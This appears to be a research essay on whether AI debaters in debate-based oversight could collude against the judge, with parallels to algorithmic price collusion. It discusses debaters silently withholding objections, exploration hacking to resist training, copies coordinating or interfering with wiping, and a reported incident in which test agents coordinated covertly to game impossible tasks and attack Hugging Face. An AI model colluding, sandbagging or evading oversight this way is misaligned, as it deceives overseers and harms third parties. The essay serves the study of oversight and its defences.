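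Counting losses works only if the judge's mistakes are random. If the judge always gets a certain kind of question wrong, Alice can build a false argument on such questions, and repetition will not expose her. Training could help her find those questions, since Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to make the same errors on many problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems future protocols need to address.

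The proofs also assume that both debaters only want to win. Under Li and colleagues' rules, if Bob wanted to protect Alice, he could always pick a true subclaim, and her lie would never reach the judge. The developer could prevent this by having an ordinary program calculate the weights and make the random choice. Prover-estimator debate is harder to guard against such collusion because it needs Bob's own estimates. If he agreed with Alice's false answer and she never disputed his probabilities, she would earn the same reward as for an honest answer, whatever the judge said.

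## Collusion between two AI debaters

Rewarding debaters for exposing false claims helps the judge only if the debaters pursue that reward. Two debaters might instead collude by staying silent about the flaws they notice in each other's arguments, benefiting themselves and harming the judge, as lawyers in a "conspiracy of agents" do to their clients. The judge would then read no serious objection from either side and could easily accept a false answer. But game theory gives a simple reason to think that debaters who care only about winning could not keep colluding, however often they met.

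### Why threats fail in a zero-sum game

Irving and colleagues designed debate as a zero-sum game, and so did Brown-Cohen and colleagues. If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the payoffs add up to 1, but subtracting half a point from each makes the sum zero without changing anyone's incentives. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a standard theorem about two-player zero-sum games in its general mathematical model of debate. In these games, a given player's average payoff is the same in every equilibrium. This payoff is called the value of the game, and the player can secure it whatever the opponent does. For two equally able debaters, the value is 0.5.

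Suppose two debaters agree to stay silent about flaws in each other's arguments, and each wins half the time. If one spots a flaw that would win the current debate, it scores 1 by exposing it, instead of an average of 0.5. The other can threaten to fight hard in every later debate, but that cannot push the first debater's average below 0.5, which is what it got under the pact. The first debater therefore loses nothing later by exposing the flaw, so it gains from doing so even if it values later debates almost as much as the present one.

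Taking turns to win does not work either. Suppose the debaters agree that A will lose today, B will lose tomorrow, and so on. With δ = 0.9, A's wins on every second day are worth about 4.7 in total. A can secure 0.5 per debate by always fighting, which is worth 5, so A does better to refuse. B faces the same choice when its turn to lose arrives. The payoffs in each debate always add up to 1, so any pact that gives one debater more than it could secure by fighting must give the other less.

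Opposing lawyers differ from debaters who care only about winning, because both sides in the litigation game lose when disclosure breaks down. Such debaters have no joint gain from cooperating, so neither can threaten the other with its loss.

Collusion by withholding facts also fails if either debater reveals them. Kovařík and Carey analysed a simplified debate in which the debaters take turns revealing facts that the judge can check. Any fact that changes the judge's belief either helps one debater and hurts the other or makes no difference to either. If the answer depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, either debater can reveal them all alone.

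The argument assumes that debaters play well enough to secure the value. A debater that had practised only against lenient opponents might win just 40 percent of its debates against one that fought hard. At δ = 0.9, losing 0.1 in every later debate would total 0.9, more than the half point the debater gains by speaking up. In self-play, however, the opponent has had the same lenient practice and may be unable to carry out the threat.

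### What a small shared benefit changes

Kovařík and Carey warned that debaters gain reasons to collaborate once their rewards are no longer zero-sum. The risk depends on how far the rewards depart from zero-sum and how much weight the debaters give to later debates.

Suppose that each debater gets an extra benefit c from every debate in which both stay silent. Silence then pays 0.5 + c per debate. A debater that exposes a flaw gets 1 now and 0.5 in each later debate, because the opponent never stays silent again. Silence is at least as good when

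$$\frac{0.5+c}{1-\delta} \ge 1+\frac{0.5\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad c \ge \frac{1-\delta}{2}.$$

At δ = 0, c must be at least 0.5, which is what the debater gives up by not taking a certain win. At δ = 0.9, the minimum is only 0.05. This is the same inequality used at the start for an advocate's honesty. Here, breaking the pact brings a gain of 0.5 − c and then a loss of c in each later debate, and detection is certain because the opponent hears the objection.

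Giving debaters a stake in future debates therefore has a drawback for developers, because it encourages a debater to keep colluding with its opponent as well as to protect its reputation with the judge. In the earlier example, the threat of the judge's distrust deterred invented quotations once δ was above about 0.62. At that δ, the shared benefit needed to sustain silence has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.19.

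Collusion is even easier to sustain when the judge often fails to recognise a good objection. If exposing a flaw raises a debater's chance of winning from 50 percent to only 60 percent, the debater gains 0.1 by speaking up instead of 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.1 × (1 − δ).

| δ | Smallest c if exposing a flaw always wins | Smallest c if it wins 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
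| 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The debate rules matter for the same reason. In the earlier example of prover-estimator debate with one level of subclaims, Bob loses 1/16 of a point if he accepts Alice's false answer and nothing if he correctly rejects it. A private benefit slightly above 1/16 would be enough to keep him quiet in a single debate. With three levels, the first reward shrinks to 1/256. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof that debaters do better by being honest requires small early stakes, so debaters who care about anything besides the reward lose little by ignoring it.

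A developer could give debaters a reputation with the judge without giving them a relationship with each other by showing the judge each debater's record, drawing opponents at random from a large pool, and hiding the debaters' names from each other. The judge could still punish a lie, but a debater could not single out opponents that had been lenient before and be lenient in return. This would work less well in self-play, because a debater may know that it always faces a copy of itself.

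The threshold shows when silence can last, but not whether debaters would start it. Criticising each other in every debate is also an equilibrium, just as hiding is in the litigation game. Two debaters that begin training by criticising each other would have to stop at about the same time to reach silence, though pricing algorithms in simulations have learned similar restraint without any agreement.

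### Where the benefit could come from

Opposing lawyers who prolong a dispute both gain from their clients' fees. AI debaters have no clients to bill, but they could share a benefit from at least three other sources.

The debaters may have aims that did not come from debate. A language model is trained on enormous amounts of text and usually in many other ways, any of which might leave it with a preference about what the judge believes. If both debaters want the judge to approve the same piece of software, both benefit when neither mentions its faults.

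*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies a one-off debate between two agents. Each agent gets a payoff of 1 if the human selects it, and also cares slightly whether the human's answer is right. The agents name their answers one after the other. If they agree, the human has to accept their answer and selects one of them at random. If they disagree, each presents evidence and the human chooses between them.

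Suppose two agents debate a question with two possible answers, and the right answer is slightly easier to support. An agent gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing, but each loses 0.1 if the human reaches the right answer. If both name the wrong answer, each gets 0.5 on average. But if the second agent names the right answer instead, it wins the debate and gets 0.9. The first agent can foresee this, so both name the right answer, although both would have preferred to settle on the wrong one.

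This result doesn't always favour the truth. If the truth is slightly harder to support, two agents who would like the human to be right both give the wrong answer. Adding a third agent also changes the outcome, because the answer that more agents support gets more evidence and wins. Three agents who slightly prefer the human to be mistaken therefore all give the wrong answer. Sornwanee assumes that the agents know the truth and reason perfectly about each other, but real debaters do not.

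Repeated play would weaken the protection that two competing agents provide. If the two agents in the example met repeatedly, their preference that the human be mistaken would act as a shared benefit of 0.1. By the formula above, they could keep naming the wrong answer whenever δ was at least 0.8.

Shared weights could also lead two debaters to collude. Two copies of one model probably have the same aims, so whatever one gains from a misled judge, the other gains too. They may not need threats to keep each other silent. A debater that expects its copy to make the same choice would compare a payoff of 0.5 + c from joint silence with 0.5 from joint exposure, so any positive c would be enough to keep it silent, even in a single debate.

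Ordinary training favours exposing the flaw because it treats the opponent's speech as given and rewards the words that won, without making that comparison. But a developer might train several versions of a model separately and keep the one with the highest average reward in self-play. Each version wins half of its debates against itself however well it argues, so only c can make their average rewards differ, and the silent versions receive it. Population-based training had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Testing each version against the other versions would avoid the problem.

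A developer could also create the benefit by accident, by adding a reward term unrelated to truth. Suppose the reward deducts 0.02 for every 100 words, to keep debates short, and a serious exchange of objections adds 300 words to each side. Each debater's reward is then 0.06 higher if they skip the exchange. That is far too little to keep either debater silent under a per-debate reward, but it is just enough at δ = 0.9. A bonus for following a required format would have the same effect if debaters found it easier to earn when they had nothing to dispute.

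Some scoring rules are much further from zero-sum. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a rule that gives a debater 1 point for an apparently decisive rebuttal, takes 2 points from the debater it rebuts, and gives 0 to a debater that concedes. Suppose each debater has one chance to rebut the other. If both use it, each ends with −1. If neither does, each ends with 0. If only one does, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. Rebutting is the better choice in a single debate, so the rule rewards criticism. Over repeated debates, however, this is a prisoner's dilemma like the lawyers', and two debaters could sustain silence if δ were at least 0.5.

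### Flaws that neither debater looks for

A debate without objections does not prove collusion, because both debaters may have missed the flaw. In an obfuscated argument, finding the flaw would take more computation than either debater has. In other cases, a debater could find it but was never rewarded in training for looking.

Suppose a critic checks the units in a calculation once in 10,000 debates on average, and the check would always win the debate. In a training run of 5,000 debates, there is a 61 percent chance that the critic never checks the units. Training then never rewards the check, so the critic does not learn to make it. Neither debater gains from this omission, and both would use the objection if they found it.

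A colluding debater knows about the flaw and leaves it out because silence serves it better. Longer training on more varied debates should gradually teach the critic to check units. But it may do nothing about a debater that recognises a winning objection and keeps withholding it, since training can reward only what the debater says. Researchers call this avoidance "exploration hacking", because the model controls which strategies it tries and so influences what it learns. The transcripts and the record of wins and losses could look the same in both cases.

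### A safety case that depends on debaters trying to win

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. They worried mainly that such a system could sabotage research by producing false results. In their scenario, the system works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back something like a research paper, and is then wiped before the next task.

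Buhl and colleagues rest the case on four claims:

1. Training has made the system good at the debate game.
2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The system will not become much less honest while it is in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

By honesty they mean giving correct answers, which is stricter than not asserting what one believes to be false.

Collusion mainly threatens the first claim. Buhl and colleagues call a pair of debaters good at the game when neither could raise its average reward much by changing its policy, the way it plays across all debates. Under an ordinary per-debate reward, two debaters that ignore winning objections are not good at the game, because either could win more by raising them. So if the first claim is true, it rules out this kind of collusion.

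A developer can see when the debaters' rewards stop changing, but this doesn't rule out collusion, since both debaters might be avoiding the same objections. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards from strategies they haven't tried. An advantage is that the developer only has to find out whether the model could have earned more reward, and doesn't have to decide whether it is scheming, which is hard to define.

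They suggest several ways to look for the missing reward. A developer could freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If Alice's reward hardly falls, there was probably little left for Bob to find. The developer could also have a trusted model make many attempts at each debate and keep the best, which gives a rough minimum for what a debater should be able to discover with more training. Finally, the developer could look for signs of unexplored strategies in the model's weights, or for situations in which the model would answer the same question differently.

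None of these yet provides a guarantee. The test with the frozen Alice, for example, works only if Bob tries to win. A Bob that shares Alice's weights and aims might keep ignoring the same flaws, and Alice's steady reward would then be falsely reassuring. Training a separate model to play Bob would make the test more convincing. The worry has some experimental support. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models deliberately trained to hold back could resist reinforcement learning in some settings.

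Buhl and colleagues call the lack of exploration guarantees "a major gap" in their argument. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle to the first claim, but describe this view as "mostly a hunch". Training could instead get stuck where only a large change would help, and they have no good evidence against that.

A reward that covers later debates would create a further problem. An exploration guarantee tests whether the debaters have passed up reward. With δ = 0.9 and a shared benefit of 0.06 in the reward itself, silence can be each debater's best policy as long as the other also stays silent. A colluding pair could then satisfy the first claim, because they would have passed up no reward. The second claim would fail, because debaters could be good at the game without being honest. The per-debate reward that prevents a debater from having a reputation helps here, because it makes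 silence about a winning objection a mistake.

Even when the debaters compete as intended, the second claim leaves open what their arguments convey to the judge besides the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) showed that a correct verdict does not settle this question.

To support the third claim, Buhl and colleagues would keep debating and retraining the system while it is in use. For the fourth, they assume the worst about every remaining error and argue that sabotage would require more bad actions than the system could get away with in one task. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions per task, one in a thousand is bad on average, and sabotage needs five bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least five in a single task is about 0.4 percent. If the system could combine its errors across ten tasks, the chance would be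 about 97 percent.

The argument needs each task to be isolated from the others. Wiping the data centre should help, but the system might interfere with the wiping. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because each could work out what the others would do.

The same worry applies to the developers' final check on the system's research papers. A version of the model debates each paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If each debate independently missed a false claim 30 percent of the time, all five debates would miss it only about 0.2 percent of the time. If the debaters had a shared reason to ignore the claim, they might ignore it in all five.

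Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong case for safety this way. They offer the outline as a guide to what researchers would have to establish.

### Objections from readers

Readers raised these points in the comments on the forum version of *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. One commenter argued that intelligent debaters would realise that a developer had set up the contest to control them, and that both might prefer escaping that control to winning any debate. The commenter compared them to prisoners whose captor makes them compete, and thought the larger game was a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which the players gain most by cooperating. If so, c in the formula could be much larger than any reward from the debate.

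Marie Buhl, the paper's first author, replied from her account Marie_DB that she was "definitely also worried" about collusion between debaters. Her answer was the exploration guarantee. A debater that deliberately ignores a flaw could earn more in that debate by pointing it out, so evidence that no such gains remain is also evidence against collusion. She added that the paper only briefly suggests ways to get this evidence and that nobody knows yet whether they will work.

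The reply addresses the right question because it doesn't depend on knowing what the debaters want. The reward doesn't include an outside aim, however large c is, so silence leaves a gap that a good enough test could find. But a larger c gives the debaters more reason to keep the test from finding that gap.

Another commenter expected the debaters, the simulated human judge, or all three together to persuade someone to let them out. The commenter also doubted that two superhuman debaters would settle on explaining difficult truths to the judge, and thought they would more likely compete to manipulate the judge. Buhl conceded that the argument about the setting was the weakest part of the case and that the paper said too little about whether the safeguards would stay in place. She was unsure whether debaters would become honest or manipulative. She thought honesty was more likely when a debate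 narrows to a single small claim, because a debater can then lose over one inconsistency instead of burying it among many claims.

Buhl said that the paper did not much address collusion with the judge. The judge model would need only human-level ability in a narrow field, so it might be too weak to manipulate its own training. That seems a reasonable hope for the judge, but it would not stop two stronger debaters from agreeing on what to show the judge.

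The most detailed criticism was that the safety case moves most of the difficulty into the exploration guarantee. The commenter imagined an AI system that knows an arbitrary password which people could check but would never guess. If the password were 12 random letters, random attempts would succeed about once in 95 quadrillion tries, so the system would never reveal it by chance during training and be rewarded for doing so. A guarantee that covered every such secret would require a system that willingly told people anything they could verify. The commenter thought building one would be almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem, which is to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

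The commenter also thought that developers could handle some cases at some levels of ability without a complete solution. A flaw in an argument is usually easier to find than a random password, because the opponent can read the argument and try ordinary objections. The password example is therefore a stronger objection to a guarantee for all debates than to one limited to a particular kind of debate.

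The same commenter argued that the guarantee might fail even if the debaters hide nothing, because the number of possible debates grows exponentially with their length and training can try only a tiny fraction of them. More training would probably always make the debaters a little better, so the rewards would never level off completely, and a developer would need another way to decide how much skill is enough.

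### Coordination among agents that were not opponents

An incident in July 2026 offers evidence of how readily AI agents coordinate. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

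Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score, which would have greatly benefited them all. One agent's success did not make another fail, so they had nothing to gain by exposing each other. The zero-sum argument did not apply to them because they were not opponents in a debate, and the incident is weak evidence about how rivals would behave.

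It is more informative about what coordination requires. The agents gave themselves names, built on each other's work over several days and assigned each other tasks. They acquired the lasting identities and shared memory that a reputation needs, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. Wiping or separating copies may therefore protect less reliably than it seems to.

Some agents also risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group. The formula above would predict less cooperation, because under it each debater stays silent only when it benefits from silence. But METR reports that some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

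The investigators, two from METR and one from the research organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many and too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the investigators say they note every removal that was important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for the restrictive terms and wanted investigators to have full editorial independence.

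The forum version also mentions an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part. A debater that refused to join a pact would help the judge only if it also pointed out the flaw.

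## Pricing algorithms and language models in repeated games

Two sellers who want higher prices find it hard to start colluding, just as two debaters who would gain from silence do, because the first seller to raise its price loses customers to the other. In simulations, learning programs have often managed to raise prices together anyway, without exchanging messages.

### Two programs in a simulated market

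*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market with two pricing programs. Each sells a product that costs 1 to make. In every period, both programs choose at the same time from the same 15 prices. The cheaper product sells more, and customers can also buy neither. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither program could earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.92.

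The programs use Q-learning. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), which stand for the long-run value of charging price a after the two sellers charged the pair of prices s. With 15 prices, the table has 3,375 entries. When a program has charged a price and earned a profit π, it changes the estimate for that price to

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here s′ is the pair of prices the sellers have just charged, and α is the weight given to new evidence, which is 0.15 in the main experiment. The term with the discount factor δ credits today's price with the profits it makes possible later, and a per-debate reward has no such term.

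The programs start with no knowledge of the market and no instruction to collude. At first they choose prices at random. As they learn, they choose the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

Over 1,000 sessions, the programs gained on average 85 percent of the extra profit that monopoly prices would have brought. With other settings for α and the amount of experimentation, they gained between 70 and 90 percent. The share fell to 64 percent with three sellers and 56 percent with four.

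High prices alone do not prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices would raise their profits. Calvano and colleagues therefore worked out the best reply to each program's final strategy. In about half the sessions, both programs were playing the best reply to each other, and on average a program earned only 0.2 percent less than the best reply would have.

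They also forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. For example, when both had been charging 1.78, the rival cut its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and typically cost the program that made it 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profits.

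Gilson and Mnookin thought that litigators who misread each other's moves could keep retaliating for a long time. The pricing programs avoided such long retaliation, probably because they had learned while both were still trying prices at random. Some of those random prices were cuts, so if both programs had responded to any cut by keeping their prices low permanently, they would soon have been stuck at low prices.

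### When the programs cannot look ahead or back

The calculation used for the litigation game shows how patient the programs have to be. At a convenient scale, each seller in this market earns 22.3 per period at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price. The best one-period cut from the monopoly price earns about 41. If the rival then charged the competitive price for good, keeping the price high would be worthwhile when

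$$\delta \ge \frac{41-33.8}{41-22.3}\approx 0.39.$$

The simulations roughly follow this prediction, although profits began to fall well before δ got that low. At δ = 0.35 the programs gained only 16 percent of the extra profit. Some of that may come from the limited choice of prices, because a program that picked the available price just above the competitive one would gain about 12 percent. The gain rose slightly at lower values of δ, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to how δ affects the speed of learning.

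Programs with no memory of past prices, which could not punish a price cut, also gained little. This supports the view that the high prices depended on punishment. Cooperation in other games may not depend on it, since Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents sometimes cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma even at δ = 0.

### Slow learning and artificial markets

The most common objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) compares these results with a pace of one change an hour, at which a million periods would take 114 years.

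Calvano and colleagues replied that profits started to rise long before the programs had finished learning, and that firms could train the programs in a simulation first. To test the second point, they gave trained programs new partners. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 percent, so most of what the programs had learned worked only with the old partner. But the gain recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

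Faster algorithms weaken the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* tested more advanced algorithms in the same simulated market, and in some runs they learned collusive prices much sooner. The paper attributes part of the delay to experimentation. A rival that is still experimenting sets prices at random and does not punish price cuts, so a program cannot learn to collude until the rival has mostly stopped.

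Another worry is that the two programs were identical. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, reports that when researchers paired a Q-learning program with a faster learner that used a neural network, the faster one exploited the slower one instead of colluding. Differences between the sellers mattered less. Calvano and colleagues still found a gain of 71 percent when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's.

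Economists have also disagreed about whether such programs collude or only fail to find better prices. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes analysed programs that, like those of Calvano and colleagues, update only the estimate for the price they have just charged. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious* that the two sets of results differ because the programs explore differently, and that programs that explore at random learn genuine collusion. The forced price cuts are good evidence for this, at least in the market that Calvano and colleagues used.

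Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because firms seldom reveal what software they use. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and inferred from sudden changes in pricing which ones had adopted pricing software. Profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. Collusion would produce this pattern, but the researchers could not observe what the software had learned. In an article on competition policy, Calvano and colleagues call algorithmic collusion a real risk but say its seriousness is still hard to assess.

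### Language models that set prices

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, avoided the problem of slow learning by having GPT-4, a language model, set prices in nearly the same market without training it for the task. In each of 300 periods, the model read the results of up to 100 earlier periods and its own notes from the previous period, then chose a price. They told it to seek the highest long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was also a program.

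Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one, they repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profit. In the other, they wrote that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level, and with the first, total profits came close to those of a monopoly.

They later repeated the test of the first version with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The table compares the results for which they report averages. The last column is calculated from the average profits.

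| Pricing agents | Average price | Share of possible extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pricing | 1.47 | 0% |
| GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 55% |
| GPT-4, told this and to prefer earlier profits | 1.69 | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, told not to undermine profit | 1.79 | 43% |
| Monopoly pricing | 1.92 | 100% |

The models may have set high prices partly to avoid price wars. Many of the sentences in their notes that mentioned price wars were about avoiding them, and these were more common under the first version. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early points in the runs and replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The next price rose by 0.039 on average. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered it by 0.038. Both changes are small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92. Each replacement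 also erased the model's other notes, but that alone cannot explain the opposite effects.

The evidence that the models punished price cuts is weaker than for Q-learning. Under the first version, a model's price moved by about a tenth of the competitor's last price change, and under the second by about a fiftieth. These figures are correlations from ordinary play, not responses to a price cut that the experimenters imposed.

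When a model given the first version of the instructions competed against one given the second, the second model charged less and earned more. A model that avoids price wars is therefore vulnerable to a competitor that undercuts it. If firms kept whichever instructions earned the most against a mixed set of competitors, they might abandon the first version, which is more collusive.

### Patience and instructions against collusion

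A lower discount factor nearly eliminated collusion between the Q-learning programs, but telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference. GPT-4 even mentioned price wars in its notes more often than before. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to make it less important, may have led the model to consider it more. The instruction also did not specify how much to discount later profits, and a seller with a discount factor of δ = 0.9 prefers earlier profits but still has ample reason to collude.

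*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) varied patience more directly. When two identical agents were patient (δ = 0.95), they raised prices by 22 percent using DeepSeek-R1 and by 57 percent using a closed-source model. Short-sighted agents charged less. Pairing unlike agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size alone did not prevent it.

An explicit instruction not to collude had the largest effect. Prices fell to between 1.03 and 1.05, just above the cost of production. This was far below the competitive price, so the models seem to have followed the instruction without working out their best price.

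Models can also collude in ways other than raising prices. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models ran firms that sold several products. With a lasting memory, they divided the market by specialising, although they could not message each other. Fish and colleagues mention a test by the company Andon Labs in which models communicated with each other to collude.

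### Experiments with a visible record

Price experiments show how competitors treat each other, but not whether they tell the truth. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured honesty directly by having language models act as merchants and write listings for products whose real features the experimenters knew. Under pressure to outsell competitors, the models made up features at rates of 63 to 80 percent, despite instructions to be honest.

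The simulated marketplace cannot check the listings and has data only on how often customers complain. It gives each merchant a star rating that affects later sales. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so a penalty for each complaint would also hurt honest merchants. Customers also check a trusted merchant's claims less carefully, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. The same problem arises with the judge in Better Chancery's article, who skims papers from lawyers he trusts.

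Yang and colleagues therefore reduce a merchant's reputation r, which runs from 0 to 1, by

$$P=c\,(1+\lambda r)\max(0,\;D-\tau),$$

where D is the complaint rate, τ is the rate the marketplace forgives, and c sets the overall severity. In their simulation τ is about 0.075 and λ about 3.6. A merchant with complaints from 5 percent of customers loses nothing. At 17.5 percent, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation left. This makes up for the assumption that a fully trusted merchant's misled customers complain only about a fifth as often. The marketplace cannot measure that figure, so it has to guess it.

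Yang and colleagues tested whether the penalty made the merchants more honest by comparing them with merchants whose ratings stayed high even if they lied. The penalised merchants made up far fewer features with every model tested. But the effect depended on a short note that merchants received after a round in which their rating fell. It reminded them to watch their reputation and sales and to reconsider anything that might have reduced them.

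A placebo note with the same timing did not explain the improvement, and stating the reputation rule in the instructions did not produce the same kind of self-correction. The models could therefore respond to a damaged reputation by becoming more honest, but they needed a strong hint. They were only prompted, so the experiment does not show that they would learn this from lost sales alone.

Most experiments with visible records test cooperation instead. In a donation game, one player can give up a small amount so that another gains a larger one. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) has language models play this game with partners they never meet again, so a generous player can benefit only if others hear about it through public gossip. This is closer to judges who warn each other about a lawyer than to two lawyers who meet again, and it adds the problem that the gossip could be false.

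In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) let donors see how recipients had treated others. The most successful agents' strategies passed to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents did much better than groups of GPT-4o agents, so the same kind of record can have very different effects on different models.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) argues that caring about the future promotes cooperation. It uses Q-learning agents, which learn from playing the game. Each agent sees its partner's reputation, good or bad, with probability q, and otherwise treats the partner as good. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, agents refuse to help anyone they know to be bad, and one helpful act restores a good reputation. An agent that refuses to help a good partner keeps 1 point now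 but loses 3q points on average in the next game. Helping is worthwhile when 3δq is at least 1, where δ is the weight an agent gives the next game relative to the current one. If δ is 0.9, agents must see reputations at least about 37 percent of the time for helping to be worthwhile.

These games would reward a liar who donated generously, whereas a record of truthfulness has to compare words with facts. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) comes closer to such a record. Its 20 agents, run by the model gpt-5-mini, declare what they will do before they act. In some versions of the game their instructions allow them to lie, and in some they can see how often their neighbours did what they had declared. This kind of record can show whether agents keep their promises, but not whether a debater's claims about the world are true.

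### How far the results apply to debate

Two sellers who collude perfectly raise their combined profit by about half. Two debaters who receive only a win or a loss cannot gain this way, because their combined reward is fixed. Calvano and colleagues point out that a program trained by playing a zero-sum board game such as Go against itself can apply almost everything it learned to a new opponent, but a pricing program has to learn to coordinate with each new partner.

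If debaters did share some other benefit, the pricing experiments would become more relevant. They support rewarding each debate separately and hiding earlier debates from the debaters, two of the precautions already discussed. The sharp fall in profits after a change of partner also supports drawing opponents at random from a large pool, though less strongly in self-play.

Auctions resemble debates more closely than pricing does, since only one bidder can win each item. Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. Each agent's average profit was 11.5 percent of the item's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids meant higher profits, and 0.6 percent when they stressed that higher bids won more auctions. Bidders, unlike debaters, can share a gain by keeping the price low. Instructions that stressed winning, as debaters' instructions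 usually do, were enough to remove nearly all of that gain.

But instructions may matter less once training begins. An instruction against collusion could fail if training rewarded collusion, just as Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to ignore the instruction to give wrong answers. A model's tendency to avoid starting price wars also might not survive training that rewarded it for exposing an opponent's mistakes.

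The marketplace experiment's results on honesty are encouraging, but they depend on customers finding out that a merchant misled them. Someone who buys a "fully waterproof" jacket that leaks will find out when it rains, but a judge who accepts a false answer to a question that people cannot check may never learn that it was false.
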